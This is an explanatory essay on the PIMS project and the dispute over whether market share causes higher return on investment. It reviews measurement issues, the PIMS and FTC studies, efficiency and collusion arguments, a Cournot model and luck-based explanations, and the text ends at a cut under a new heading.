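# Market share and profitability: the PIMS correlation and the dispute over its cause

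## Market share, profitability and the PIMS project

A business's market share is its percentage of all sales in a market. In the early 1970s, a group of large American companies began to pool records of their separate businesses in a project named Profit Impact of Market Strategy, or PIMS. Researchers who analysed the records found that businesses with large market shares tended to earn a higher return on invested capital than those with small shares. Many managers concluded that they should try to increase their market share. Critics answered that a good product, low costs or luck can bring a business both customers and profit, and that pursuing market share for its own sake may therefore bring no profit. Edwards (1994), in *Market Share, Profitability and Implications for Strategy Formulation*, traces the dispute to the 1930s, when economists began to relate the structure of an industry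 to the profits of its firms.

### Measuring share and return

If the restaurants in one town buy 500,000 loaves of bread a year for $2 million, and one bakery supplies 80,000 of those loaves for $400,000, the bakery's market share is 20% by revenue and 16% by loaves. The two shares differ because the bakery charges $5 a loaf, while the average price is $4. Marketing Dictionary's *market share* gives both versions and adds that no method of calculating share is generally accepted, even though share is probably the most important single measure in marketing. Different methods can produce different trends over the years as well as different figures for one year.

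The choice of market affects measured share more than the choice between loaves and dollars. If all the bread sold in town, including to households, came to $10 million, the bakery's share would be 4%. If the market were only the sourdough that restaurants buy, worth $500,000, and the bakery supplied $300,000 of it, its share would be 60%. The bakery and its profit are the same in both cases. PIMS left the choice to each business, which reported its share of its served market, the part of a market in which it says it competes. For the bakery, that is bread for the town's restaurants.

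Edwards quotes the definition of market share that three of the project's researchers published in 1974: a business's dollar sales in a given period divided by the sales of all competitors in the same market. In this definition, the market includes the products, customer types and places directly related to the business's activities. Edwards also reports Day's 1983 objection that such an analysis assumes each market has a single correct boundary. He accepts this but thinks that statistical work needs one definition, and that the managers' own is the best available for questions of strategy.

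Relative market share is a business's market share divided by that of its largest rival, or by the combined share of its largest rivals. If a bakery has 20% of sales to restaurants in its town and its largest rival has 40%, its relative share is one half. If its three largest rivals have 40%, 15% and 5%, its share relative to all three is one third. The measure is useful because a business with 20% of its market may face one much larger rival or may be the largest among many small competitors.

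Return on investment (ROI) is a business's profit as a percentage of the capital invested in it. A bakery with $200,000 invested in ovens, a van and stock that makes a profit of $30,000 a year has an ROI of 15%. According to Edwards, most PIMS studies used ROI as their only measure of performance.

Many later studies report an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity that goes with a 1% change in another. Suppose the bakery's share rises from 20% to 22%, a 10% increase, while its ROI rises from 15% to 15.75%, a 5% increase. The elasticity of ROI with respect to share is then 0.5. A study can estimate an elasticity without establishing which quantity affected the other, or whether either did.

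### From General Electric to a shared database

PIMS began at General Electric in the 1960s, when Sidney Schoeffler analysed the finances and strategies of the company's many business units and built what he called a Profit Optimizing Model. Corporate management checked the divisions' plans and forecasts against it. Robert Buzzell, a marketing professor at Harvard Business School, developed the approach further while running the Marketing Science Institute, a non-profit that companies and academics had set up to work on marketing problems together.

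According to Buzzell's own account, reprinted in INFORMS's *Robert (Bob) Buzzell*, the institute started PIMS in 1970 to extend the General Electric work to many more companies and industries. General Electric's endorsement and the names of the institute and Harvard helped with recruitment, and 57 large US corporations had joined by late 1972. That may be why Farris and Moore, in *The Profit Impact of Marketing Strategy Project*, date the project's start to 1972. More than 500 companies eventually took part for varying periods, and they supplied the data and helped pay for the research. By the mid-1980s, they included foreign and smaller companies.

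The companies were curious because many of them owned dozens of unrelated businesses and had to decide each year which to fund. Farris and Moore recount that diversified companies were already using charts that sorted businesses by market share and market growth to steer funds towards those in a strong competitive position. The best-known chart came from the Boston Consulting Group, and Edwards points out that it is based on the assumption that share and profitability are related in a particular way. Managers were therefore already committing capital based on a relationship that few of them could check.

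### What the member companies reported

Each member filled in a long questionnaire for each business it entered in the database. The unit of analysis was a single business with its own products, customers and competitors, which was a real advance on earlier research. Shepherd's 1972 study of share and profit, for example, drew on a published directory of the largest American firms. Such a firm might make both jet engines and light bulbs but report one profit figure for the two, and it has no meaningful single market share. Shepherd tried to exclude the most diversified firms, but Edwards doubts that this could have solved the problem in a sample drawn mainly from the country's 500 largest.

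The questionnaire covered four years for each business, so researchers could compare businesses over the same period and follow each one from year to year.

Companies were unwilling to hand their accounts to strangers, so they disguised the dollar figures. If the bakery multiplied every amount by 0.7, it would report a profit of $21,000 on an investment of $140,000, and its ROI would remain 15%. Its market share would also be unchanged if it scaled the size of the market by the same factor. Farris and Moore warn that most of the financial figures are useful only as ratios. This limits what the data can show about the advantages of size, because a researcher can see that a business is twice the size of its nearest competitor but not whether it turns over $5 million or $500 million.

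Much of the questionnaire asked a business to compare itself with its three leading competitors. The business reported their market shares and indexed its own prices and costs against theirs. For quality, it gave the percentages of its output that were superior, equivalent and inferior to what these rivals offered. Other items covered image, service, advertising effort, the age of the market and whether the business had entered it early or late. The questions ranged in format from percentages to three-point and five-point scales. Farris and Moore count this variety as a strength, because people who answer a long run of identical scales tend to stop thinking about each one.

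Accounting systems do not record relative quality, and company records had rarely included anything like it. But the ratings came from the businesses themselves, and a manager whose division has had several good years may well rate its products higher than a customer would. The rating then partly reflects the profit that researchers use it to explain. The businesses were also not a random sample, because they belonged to companies that chose to join, and most of these companies were large at the start.

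### Why share and profit might go together

Suppose a researcher finds in these records that share and ROI rise together. At least four explanations could account for this, and more than one may apply to the same set of businesses.

A large market share may itself raise profit. The bakery that sells the most bread may get its flour at a discount, or run one full van where its rivals run several half-empty ones. It may also be able to charge restaurants more because they have few other suppliers.

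A company may gain market share because it is already profitable. A bakery that has done well for some years, for example, can afford a second oven and a salesman, and it can survive a price war that would close a weaker competitor.

A common cause may raise both market share and profitability. If a bakery makes the best bread in town, more restaurants will buy from it and pay higher prices, even if its size brings no benefit of its own. Skilled management would have the same effect, and so would luck, such as having opened next to the street where the new restaurants opened. *Competitor Oriented Objectives The myth of Market Share* (2022) interprets the published correlations this way, arguing that firms with better offerings tend to win larger shares, but that this does not mean a firm will become more profitable by seeking share.

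Part of the correlation may also come from how researchers construct the two figures, since sales enter into both market share and profit. If the bakery's bookkeeper enters $20,000 of January's deliveries in December but leaves the matching costs in January, the year's share rises to about 21% and the ROI from 15% to 25%, though the bakery has sold no more bread. Farris, Parry and Webster (1989) pointed out in *Accounting for the Market Share-ROI Relationship* that ROI is tied by definition to its components, such as sales divided by investment. If a statistical model mixes these components with possible causes, such as a business's prices relative to its rivals', an arithmetical relationship can look like a causal one. They advised researchers to work out the accounting relationships before looking for causes. The choice of served market can also create overlap, because a profitable specialist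 is likely to define its market as its speciality and so report a high share, while a less focused competitor with the same sales would report a low one.

### Observing a large share and producing one

Suppose a survey of bakeries in a hundred towns finds that those with 40% of their market earn more on their capital than those with 20%. A bank deciding which bakery to lend to, knowing only the applicants' market shares, should expect a higher reported return from one with 40% than from one with 20%. On average it will be right, whichever of the four explanations is true. General Electric's managers used Schoeffler's model similarly, to judge whether a division's forecast looked reasonable for a business of its kind.

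The owner of a bakery with a 20% market share wants to know what her return would be if she raised that share to 40%. The survey can't settle this, because the bakeries it records at 40% are other businesses, which got there in their own ways and have their own recipes, locations and histories. If size cuts costs, she can expect some gain, less whatever she spends to grow. If the large bakeries grew out of earlier profits, matching their share will not give her those profits. If good bread explains both their share and their return, winning more customers for the same bread will not by itself give her their return. And if the correlation depends on how the market is defined, she could reach 60% by counting only sourdough as her market, but her profits would not change.

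She also cannot set her share directly. She can change her prices, product, advertising or delivery rounds, and each of these affects profit in its own way as well as through share. Suppose she cuts the price of a loaf from $5 to $4.50 and sells 100,000 loaves instead of 80,000, while the town buys no more bread in total. Each extra loaf costs her $3 to make and deliver. Her share by loaves rises from 16% to 20%. Her revenue rises by $50,000 and her costs by $60,000, so profit falls from $30,000 to $20,000 and ROI from 15% to 10%. Suppose instead that she keeps the price at $5 and sells the same 20,000 extra loaves by finding a better recipe that costs no more to bake. Her share is again 20%, but profit is $70,000 and ROI is 35%.

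If baking on the larger scale saved her ten cents a loaf, the price cut would still leave her with her old profit, and a bigger saving would increase it. Before she cuts the price, she needs to find out whether growth would bring savings of that size, and she can't learn that from a table of average returns at different market shares. A manager in a large company, or an AI agent instructed to raise market share, also needs to predict what an action will do before choosing it.

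By the 1980s, researchers disagreed about how far PIMS could supply such predictions. The Strategic Planning Institute, an organisation of member companies that had by then taken over the project, maintained that it had found "universal laws of the marketplace". It based this claim on a cross-sectional analysis, which compared more than 2,000 businesses over the same period. Lubatkin and Pitts (1985), in *The PIMS and the Policy Perspective*, disputed the claim. They contrasted it with the view that no two businesses are exactly alike and that there can be few if any general formulas for beating the competition. This problem is separate from the question of cause, because even if greater share did raise profit in the average business, it might not do so in a particular one.

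Edwards explains why the answer matters to everyone else. If market share strongly raised profit in every industry, all businesses would have to fight for it, and each one's gain would be a loss to the others because shares add up to 100%. If it had no such effect, a small business could be as profitable as a large one and could choose whether to grow. Governments that rule on mergers also need to know the mechanism. A merger that raises profit by lowering costs may be good for the country, but one that does so by helping the remaining firms keep prices up is probably not.

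## Comparisons across businesses: the original correlation

### The 1975 finding

Robert Buzzell, Bradley Gale and Ralph Sultan published the best-known PIMS result in "Market Share: A Key to Profitability" (*Harvard Business Review*, 1975). Among businesses in the database, those with a market share 10 percentage points higher had an ROI about 5 points higher, on average. If a bakery with 20% of its market earned 15% on its capital, one with 30% would typically earn about 20%. The article's title implies a causal link as well as a correlation.

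The PIMS result is in percentage points, whereas many later studies report elasticities. Suppose one bakery has a 20% share and a 15% ROI, and a second has a 30% share and a 20% ROI. The second bakery's share is 50% higher and its ROI is a third higher, so the elasticity is about 0.67. For two bakeries with shares of 40% and 50% and ROIs of 25% and 30%, the gap is again 5 points of ROI for 10 points of share, but the elasticity is 0.8.

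ROI equals profit margin (profit divided by sales) multiplied by sales per dollar of capital, as de Wit and Steyn set out in *The relationship between return on investment and the market share* (1988). The bakery with an ROI of 15%, for example, has a profit margin of 7.5% and sells $2 of bread for each dollar of capital. In the 1975 comparison, profit margin rose steeply with market share, while sales per dollar of capital varied much less.

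Businesses with large market shares had higher margins mainly because purchases of materials and supplies took a smaller part of their revenue. Marketing costs also took a slightly smaller part. Size may have lowered their costs, but a business can also have a low ratio of purchases to sales because it makes more of its own inputs or charges higher prices. A bakery that mills its own flour buys less from others but spends more on milling. A bakery with better bread can charge more for it. If the flour in a loaf costs $1, raising the price from $5 to $6 reduces the cost of flour from 20% of revenue to about 17%.

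Buzzell, Gale and Sultan offered three explanations for the correlation. Large businesses may have lower unit costs because of their scale. They may have market power, which lets them bargain harder with suppliers and charge customers more. Or they may have better managers, who are good at both winning customers and controlling costs. Good management is a common cause of share and profit rather than a benefit of size. De Wit and Steyn thought that neither their article nor a similar one from 1974 had explained the relationship convincingly.

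Buzzell and Gale returned to the subject in their 1987 book *The PIMS Principles*, when the database was much larger. They argued that every 10 points of share gained leads to about 3.5 points more ROI, according to Uslay, Altintig and Winsor's *An Empirical Examination of the “Rule of Three”* (2010). This figure is smaller than the one from 1975, and the claim is also of a different kind, because it is a prediction about what happens when a business gains share.

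According to Process Excellence Network's *Competing Against Price*, Buzzell and Gale also held that quality relative to competitors is the single most important factor in a business's long-run performance. Both claims could be true, but a manager would respond to the one about market share by pursuing growth and to the one about quality by improving the product.

### Evidence from outside PIMS

Other researchers had found the correlation before PIMS published it. Shepherd's 1972 study covered 231 large American manufacturers from 1960 to 1969. According to Hagin's *Efficiency in the Market Share and Profitability Relationship* (1985), Shepherd left out firms with a major merger, heavy military sales or a serious upheaval in their main industry, among others. He used regression to estimate how profitability varied with market share while holding other measured factors equal, including each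 firm's size, growth and advertising.

Shepherd (2000), reviewing such correlations in *Market Structure and Profits, Market Power and Cournot*, put the slope at about 0.2, so 10 more points of market share went with about 2 more points of return on capital. The t-ratios (each estimate divided by its standard error) were often above 5 or 6. Researchers usually treat a t-ratio above 2 as too large to attribute to chance.

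Gale's 1972 study of 106 firms between 1963 and 1967 allowed the relationship between market share and profitability to differ by kind of industry, including by concentration, the combined share of an industry's largest firms. According to Coate's *Market Share and Profitability* (1983), Gale found that either share itself or share combined with concentration mattered, but concentration alone did not.

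Shepherd and Gale both had to work with whole companies, many of which sold in several markets. In the 1970s the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American competition law, began to require large companies to report on each line of business separately. The FTC chose the companies and drew up the industry categories, so its data provide an independent check on PIMS, whose members had volunteered and defined their own markets.

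Ravenscraft (1982), in *Structure-Profit Relationships at the Line of Business and Industry Level*, analysed 1975 data on 3,007 of these lines of business in 257 manufacturing industries. He measured profit as operating income divided by sales, and held sixteen other factors equal, including industry growth, imports and advertising. Businesses with 10 more points of market share tended to have operating margins 1.6 to 1.9 points higher, depending on the estimation method. The average business had about 65 cents of assets for each dollar of sales, so this is roughly 2.4 to 2.9 points of return on assets, about half the PIMS figure for 1975. The factors Ravenscraft held equal and that year's recession may each explain some of the gap.

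Ravenscraft also examined 241 narrow industries, each with at least four businesses. Profit rose with share in 169 of them, compared with about 120 expected by chance. The relationship was significantly positive in 49 industries and significantly negative in 11. The average industry had only about a dozen businesses, so many real relationships would have been too weak to detect. Even so, the 11 negative results suggest that the average relationship should not be applied to every industry.

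Ravenscraft then let the return on advertising and on assets vary with market share, and found that share had no significant relationship with profit apart from its combination with these factors. He estimated that advertising went with higher profit only in businesses with more than about 3.7% of their market, and assets only in those with more than about 6.9%. He gave two opposite explanations for such a result. Large businesses may get more from a dollar of advertising because they are large, or they may have become large because they advertise well.

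Marshall and Buzzell (1990), in *PIMS and the FTC line‐of‐business data*, compared the two databases directly. They reasoned that, because critics had found different faults in each, the two would be unlikely to agree if either were badly flawed. The results were generally very similar, and Marshall and Buzzell traced the disagreements to particular causes rather than to the general defects that critics had alleged. The correlation is therefore hard to dismiss as a product of the PIMS questionnaire. But the comparison could not reveal weaknesses shared by both databases, which relied on accounting profits and drew heavily on large American corporations.

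De Wit and Steyn found no meaningful relationship between market share and ROI among listed South African retailers and furniture companies from 1975 to 1985. They sorted the companies into four groups, treated each group as a complete market and correlated share with ROI in every year. Only three of the 44 correlations were positive and statistically significant. However, the groups were very small, and with five companies even a correlation of 0.8 is not statistically significant. In a group of five retailers that included Edgars and Wooltru, the correlation was positive in all eleven years and above 0.6 in eight. In another group of five, which included Pick 'n Pay and OK Bazaars, it was negative in every year. These figures could reflect different relationships in different trades, or no relationship at all.

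### Coate's test of share against concentration

Before researchers had data on individual firms' shares, many compared whole industries and found higher profits where a few firms made most of the sales. They often took this as a sign of collusion. But concentrated industries also contain firms with large shares, so researchers could not tell from these comparisons whether the profits came from the firms' collective market power or from something particular to the leaders.

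Coate, an economist at the FTC, tried to separate the effects of efficiency from those of collusion. He divided each firm's market share by the combined share of the four largest firms in its industry. If one firm has 40% of a market and three others have 20% each, the leader's relative share is 0.4 and each of the others has 0.2. If four equal firms divide the market, each has a relative share of 0.25. They might collude successfully, but none is larger than the others. Coate used relative share as a measure of the efficiency that comes with being larger than one's competitors, and entered the four-firm concentration ratio separately as a measure of the scope for collusion.

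His sample was 123 large firms, none with substantial foreign sales. He averaged their figures over 1976 to 1978 to smooth out unusual years. For a firm in several industries, he calculated relative share in each and averaged the results, weighted by sales. He measured profit as the after-tax return on sales, including interest payments. He controlled for the firm's size, diversification, advertising, research spending and capital per dollar of sales, and for the growth and geographical spread of its industries.

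The coefficient on relative share was 0.0555 with a t-ratio of 2.98, or 0.0623 with a t-ratio of 3.56 when he adjusted for greater variability among some firms. With other factors equal, the leader in the four-firm example would therefore earn about 1.1 or 1.2 percentage points more on its sales than each of the others. The coefficient on concentration was slightly negative, with t-ratios of only −0.51 and −0.92.

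Coate then looked for forms of collusion that this test might have missed. He tested whether concentration had an effect only above a threshold of 45%, or a stronger effect in consumer goods, where brands may keep new competitors out. Neither change produced a significant result. When he replaced relative share with ordinary market share, an additional 10 points of share was associated with about 0.8 points more return on sales, and the equation fitted the data slightly less well.

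Ravenscraft's results help explain why the older studies had pointed to concentration. In his data on individual businesses, concentration was associated with lower profit once he held market share constant. When he combined the businesses into whole industries and left share out, concentration was weakly associated with higher profit, apparently because it was a proxy for the leading firms' shares. He found some sign of collusion in six of twenty broad industry groups, so Coate's average result does not rule out collusion in particular markets.

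Gale and Branch (1982), in *Concentration versus Market Share*, also concluded that share was the main influence and that it raised profit through economies of scale. According to Hagin, they studied 1,486 PIMS businesses and found that those with larger shares reported lower costs relative to competitors but not higher relative prices. Hagin agreed that share and profitability were correlated, but his analysis of company accounts led him to a different explanation. He found that efficiency explained part of the relationship, but that share was more closely associated with concentration and advertising, which he took as signs of an ability to raise prices.

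None of these interpretations allows for profit as a cause of market share. Coate estimated equations in which profit could affect spending on advertising and research, but not relative share itself. The coefficient on relative share hardly changed. Martin (1983), in *Market, Firm, and Economic Performance*, used the FTC data to estimate five equations that treated both profitability and market share as outcomes. Share still had a significant positive effect on profitability, but concentration did not. This is better evidence than Coate's against pure reverse causation, though it depends on Martin's assumptions about which factors affect share without directly affecting profit.

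### Objections to the markets, the members and the accounts

PIMS members defined their own markets, and critics worried that this had created part of the correlation. Ravenscraft used the FTC's fixed categories instead and still found that profit rose with market share.

Official industry categories also have problems. When Ravenscraft first divided the businesses' reported sales by the government's totals for their industries, some businesses appeared to have more than 100% of their market, because the two sources differed in how they treated goods bought for resale, installation work and shipments within a company. He also had to decide whether a compressor made for the company's own refrigerators belonged to the market for compressors or the market for refrigerators. He corrected for these differences, but an industry category can still combine products that no customer would substitute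 for one another. Errors of this kind, if unrelated to profit, usually make a real correlation look weaker, so they are a poor explanation for the one in the FTC data.

The second complaint was that PIMS members were mostly large companies that had chosen to join. A small-share business inside a large corporation may be a struggling division or a recent entrant, whereas an independent business of the same size may be a successful specialist. If PIMS included too many struggling divisions and recent entrants, it would exaggerate the disadvantage of a small share. The FTC chose its own companies, so its sample didn't depend on volunteers, but it also concentrated on large firms.

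Average market share differs greatly between the samples. Hagin gives an average of 34% for a later study by Shepherd, 20% for Gale and Branch's PIMS businesses and 6% for a study by Sturm based on published company accounts. The average in Ravenscraft's data was 3.8%. Most of these samples show a positive relationship between share and profitability, which suggests that the relationship is not limited to market leaders. However, only one of Sturm's three data sets supported the finding that share mattered more than concentration. The size of the relationship is less certain, and according to a later analysis that pooled many studies, the use of PIMS data inflated estimates of it.

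Contemporary reviewers of PIMS accepted some of the criticism without rejecting the project. Anderson and Paine (1978) examined eight aspects of PIMS and suggested improvements, but considered it the best attempt so far to collect and analyse data on what businesses do strategically. Lubatkin and Pitts (1983) conceded that some criticisms might be justified but still judged the model valid and extremely valuable.

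The third objection is that accounting profit can differ from the return an owner really receives. Suppose two bakeries with similar ovens each make $30,000 a year. The first bought its ovens long ago, and its capital is now on the books at $120,000, while the second's is at $200,000. The first reports an ROI of 25% and the second 15%. If businesses with large shares tend to be older, some of their apparent advantage may come from depreciation. Advertising causes a similar distortion, because accountants deduct its whole cost at once even if it will bring in customers for years. A new business that is still paying to become known will therefore show a low profit as well as a small share.

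Coate tested his result with four measures of profit: return on sales, return on assets, return on equity and the margin of price over cost. Relative share had a significant positive coefficient with each. Return on sales does not divide by the book value of capital, so the low book value of old equipment is unlikely to be the whole explanation. But all four measures come from accounts, so using several of them cannot correct an error that affects them all. Ravenscraft dealt with part of the advertising problem by removing 582 lines of business that had not reported in both 1974 and 1976, since many of these were new or closing.

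### Profitable businesses with small shares

Whatever the average relationship between market share and profitability, some businesses earn high returns with a small share of their market. In 1978, Hamermesh, Anderson and Harris described successful examples in Crown Cork & Seal (cans), Burroughs (computers) and Union Camp (forest products). In the early 1980s, Woo and Cooper studied profitable low-share businesses in the PIMS data itself.

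Defenders of the correlation can reply that an average has exceptions. In Ravenscraft's data, market share and the sixteen other factors together explained at most about a fifth of the variation in profit between businesses, so small businesses could easily do well and large ones badly. Studies of successful small businesses also do not show how many similar businesses failed. But the exceptions are a stronger objection to a strategy of pursuing share than to the correlation, because growth that helps the average business may not help a small one that is already profitable.

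The relationship may also not be a straight line. Uslay and colleagues tested Sheth and Sisodia's Rule of Three, the idea that a mature market tends to have three large firms that sell a full range of products, alongside small specialists. They used data from more than 160 industries, starting from 1997 and 2002, and classed firms with at least 10% of a market as possible generalists and those with less than 5% as possible specialists. Both groups outperformed the firms in between, and market leaders had less of an advantage when their share was very large.

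Fitting a single slope would hide this pattern. It would predict a higher return for a specialist that grew from 4% to 8% of its market, although firms with an 8% share did worse in these data. The comparison also does not show that growth would harm the specialist, because firms in the middle may include failed generalists whose troubles have little to do with their present size.

Market definition matters here too, because a sourdough specialist is a leader in a narrow market and a small business in a wide one. But this cannot explain all the profitable low-share businesses, because the ones Woo and Cooper found came from a database in which businesses had defined their own markets.

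### Why a larger sample would not settle the cause

PIMS and the FTC data each covered thousands of businesses, so the correlation is unlikely to have arisen by chance. The size of the samples does not help to identify the cause, however. If better bread produced the whole correlation among bakeries, surveying ten thousand towns instead of a hundred would only give a more precise estimate of the same slope.

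Researchers can compare bakers whose bread is of the same quality if they have measured that quality. Ravenscraft controlled for many features of businesses and industries, but not for skilled management. Porter, in *The Structure Within Industries and Companies' Performance*, observed that economists had generally treated firms in an industry as alike in every economically important respect except size. If firms also differ in skill or reputation, the effects of those differences may appear as effects of size in a regression that omits them.

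Holding more factors equal can also hide a real benefit of share. If a large business needs less advertising for each loaf it sells, share raises its profit partly by lowering its advertising costs. Comparing only businesses with equal advertising costs removes that benefit from the estimate. The right factors to hold equal depend on what causes what, which is the question the researcher was trying to answer.

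Schmalensee reported in 1985 that industry explained most of the differences in return that he could account for, and that market share explained extremely little. A later study of the FTC data, *How Much Does Industry Matter?*, separated stable differences from fluctuations. It attributed a very large part of the variation in returns to stable features of individual businesses and only a small part to stable features of industries. Skilled management or a good reputation would fit this result, but so would a large market share that a business had kept for years. Researchers can remove such lasting differences by following the same business over time, but this introduces other problems.

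A comparison of returns in one period also leaves out most of what businesses spent to gain their shares. A bakery that now has 40% of its market may have sold at a loss for three years to get there, and its present ROI does not include those losses. Other bakeries may have tried the same thing and closed, and a survey of surviving businesses would omit them.

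## Economic theory: why share and profit can rise together

### How a larger share could raise profit

A larger market share could itself raise a business's profit in several ways, each of which depends on conditions that only some markets meet.

Economies of scale are reductions in unit cost as output grows. If a bakery pays $60,000 a year for its oven and van, that comes to 75 cents a loaf when it sells 80,000 loaves and 50 cents when it sells 120,000. The saving ends once the oven and van are full, unless larger ones cost less per loaf. It depends on output rather than on market share itself, since a bakery with 5% of a city's trade may bake more than one with 60% of a village's. Share therefore matters only if rivals in the same market have not reached an efficient size.

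Even then, competition may pass the savings on to customers. Coate asked why five firms with 20% of a market each should earn more than twenty firms with 5% each. If the large firms have lower costs and compete hard, the price should fall until they too earn only a normal return. He thought a lead over the nearest competitors was more secure, partly because the first firm can build a plant of the best size without considering how others will respond. Scale may also account for only part of the leaders' profits. Hagin reports that Shepherd, in a 1983 study, put the savings from scale at no more than 30% of profits, on average, among firms with large shares.

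The experience curve relates a business's unit cost to its cumulative output, the total it has made so far. In its usual form, unit cost falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative output doubles. If the first unit costs C, the nth costs C × n^(−b), and a fall of 20% per doubling corresponds to a b of about 0.32. Suppose two battery makers start together and keep 40% and 20% of the market. The larger will always have made twice as many batteries, so on this curve its unit cost will be 20% lower.

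That advantage lasts only if each firm learns mainly from its own production. If competitors gain the same knowledge through suppliers, former employees or copied machines, their costs fall too. Bhattacharya, Morgan and Rego (2022), in *Examining Why and When Market Share Drives Firm Profit*, cite Tesla as an example of a firm that used its experience of making electric cars to cut its costs relative to rivals. They expected such learning to matter more in young firms, because firms find it harder to change their working methods as they age.

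A business's market power over its suppliers depends on how much they need its orders. A mill may give a discount to a bakery that takes a fifth of its flour, but not if it can easily sell that flour elsewhere. Bhattacharya and colleagues mention PepsiCo's snacks division, which uses its leading position to get better shelf space in many American shops. A business can charge its own customers more only if they have few good alternatives and there is some obstacle to new competitors. Charging more is easier when customers would find it expensive or troublesome to switch.

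Coate doubted that this explained much of the correlation, because a firm acting alone must restrict its output to raise the price, and only a firm with a very high share can expect to gain from that. If a bakery with 10% of the market bakes fewer loaves, most of the benefit from any higher price goes to its competitors. Restricting output also tends to reduce the firm's share.

A large share may also raise profit because buyers take popularity as evidence of quality. This can happen only if buyers cannot judge the product well before buying it, know which product is popular, and think that other buyers had good reasons for choosing it. Bhattacharya and colleagues cited Toyota's slogan "#1 for a Reason" and expected the effect to be stronger for services, which are hard to inspect in advance. A restaurant owner who can taste loaves from two bakeries has less need to ask which one sells better.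 If she knows that a bakery won its customers with deep discounts, she can infer little about its bread from its popularity.

Network effects occur when a product becomes more useful to each user as others adopt it. A messaging service with ten users can connect 45 pairs of people, and one with twenty can connect 190. The larger service gains an advantage only if it does not exchange messages with smaller ones. Telephone companies connect their networks, so a subscriber to a small one can still call everybody. The advantage is also weaker if people can easily use several services at once. It produces profit only if the owner can charge users or advertisers for it.

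### Demsetz's efficiency argument

Demsetz (1973), in *Industry Structure, Market Rivalry, and Public Policy*, proposed that high profits in concentrated industries could come from some firms' better performance rather than from collusion, and that this performance had also produced the concentration. Essential Scholars' *Essential UCLA School of Economics* (2023) summarises the reasoning that, even in a competitive market, an innovation may lower a firm's costs, which raises its profit directly, or give it a superior product, for which it can charge more. Customers then move to that firm, and its share grows.

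Demsetz supported this by comparing large and small firms. If firms in a concentrated industry were colluding to keep prices up, small firms selling at those prices should also earn more. According to Porter, Demsetz found that large firms were more profitable in concentrated industries than in others but small firms were not, and David Round's 1975 study of Australian data found the same.

A model with two firms shows how a cost difference can produce the correlation. The firms sell the same product, and its price in dollars is 100 minus their combined output. The stronger firm makes each unit for $20 and the weaker for $40. Each chooses the output that gives it the most profit, taking the other's output as given. Economists call this a Cournot model.

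Let s be the stronger firm's output and w the weaker firm's. The stronger firm's profit is (100 − s − w − 20) × s, which is greatest when s = (80 − w) / 2. The same calculation for the weaker firm gives w = (60 − s) / 2. Both equations hold only when s is 33.3 and w is 13.3, which makes the price $53.30. The stronger firm has 71% of the market and earns $1,111, while the weaker has 29% and earns $178. If both need the same capital for each unit of output, the stronger firm's ROI is two and a half times the weaker firm's.

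The cost difference causes both the larger share and the higher profit. A quality difference could have the same effect. If both firms had costs of $40 but buyers would pay $20 more for the stronger firm's version, the outputs and profits would be unchanged.

Now suppose the weaker firm's manager raises output to 33.3 to gain share, with no change in the firm's unit cost. If the stronger firm keeps producing 33.3, the price falls to $33.30, below the weaker firm's unit cost. If the stronger firm instead cuts its output to 23.3, its most profitable response, the price is $43.30. The table compares these results with what would happen if the weaker firm cut its unit cost to $20 and both firms then chose their most profitable outputs.

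| What happens | Weaker firm's output | Stronger firm's output | Price | Weaker firm's share | Weaker firm's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each firm chooses its best output | 13.3 | 33.3 | $53.30 | 29% | $178 |
| Weaker firm expands, stronger firm does not respond | 33.3 | 33.3 | $33.30 | 50% | −$222 |
| Weaker firm expands, stronger firm cuts output | 33.3 | 23.3 | $43.30 | 59% | $111 |
| Weaker firm cuts its unit cost to $20 | 26.7 | 26.7 | $46.70 | 50% | $711 |

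The weaker firm loses $222 if it reaches a 50% market share by expanding, but earns $711 if it gets there by cutting its costs. Even if the stronger firm gives way and the weaker firm becomes the market leader, the weaker firm earns less than it did with a 29% share.

A researcher who collected data from many such firms could easily miss this. When both firms choose their best outputs in this model, each firm's profit margin equals its market share divided by the elasticity of demand, which is the percentage by which purchases fall when the price rises by 1%. The elasticity here is 1.14, so the margins are 62.5% for the stronger firm and 25% for the weaker. A straight line through those two points predicts a margin of about 44% at a 50% share. But if the weaker firm expands to a 50% share and its rival doesn't respond, it makes a loss equal to 20% of its revenue.

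Both firms also have some market power in this model, because each restricts its output and the price stays above both firms' costs. The cost difference explains why one firm earns more than the other. But either firm can keep its profit only if other firms cannot enter the market at the same low cost. If nine firms could all produce at $20, the price would fall to $28 and each would earn $64.

Demsetz's argument is also compatible with share itself raising profit. Low costs may bring a firm more customers, and serving them may teach it to lower its costs further. The firm's original advantage would then be a common cause of share and profit, and share would add to the profit. In such a market, a firm that bought share without the original advantage would gain only the savings it learned to make by serving more customers.

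### Luck and reinvested profit

The original advantage can come from luck rather than skill. Mancke (1974), in *Causes of Interfirm Profitability Differences*, used a model and a simulation to show that chance could produce the correlation. Some firms happen to launch popular products, and their profits pay for faster growth. After some years, the firms with the largest shares have also earned the most, even if size itself brings no advantage.

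Suppose sixteen bakeries start with $100,000 of capital each. Every year a bakery has an even chance of earning 20% on its capital or nothing, and it reinvests whatever it earns. If sales are proportional to capital, each begins with 6.25% of the market. After four years, typically one bakery has had four good years, one has had none, and the rest fall in between. The luckiest has $207,360 of capital and 8.9% of the market, while the unluckiest still has $100,000 and has 4.3% of the market. Average ROI over the four years was 20% for the first and zero for the second, so a survey would find a strong correlation between share and return, even though every bakery has the same expected return of 10% next year.

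According to *Chance Explanations in the Management Sciences* (Denrell, Fang and Liu, 2015), Mancke's model predicted that changes in profitability would be uncorrelated with firm size, and Mancke found support for this. The prediction matters because a model in which luck reproduced every result of the other theories could not be tested.

Luck can keep some firms ahead for decades if its effects last. Luck that affects only one year's profit evens out over time, but a good recipe or location keeps raising profit, and the effects of successive strokes of luck can add up. Suppose two equal bakeries each make a lasting change every year, and chance decides whose change is better and by how much. The probability that the same bakery is ahead at the end of all ten years is about 35%, while the probability that each is ahead for five is only about 6%. Denrell (2004), in *Random walks and sustained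 competitive advantage*, applied this to a Cournot model in which the firms' costs drift at random, and found that lasting differences in profit were likely even though the firms started out the same. The costs of $20 and $40 in the two-firm example could have arisen in this way.

Richard Caves, Bradley Gale and Michael Porter disputed Mancke's interpretation in a 1977 comment. Mancke (1977) replied in *Interfirm Profitability Differences*, discussing both the statistical evidence and the place of random processes in an efficient, competitive economy. In 1979, Porter objected to both Mancke's and Demsetz's arguments on the grounds that less successful firms would also like to be efficient and profitable, so something must be preventing them from copying the lucky or efficient ones.

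### What stops rivals from copying

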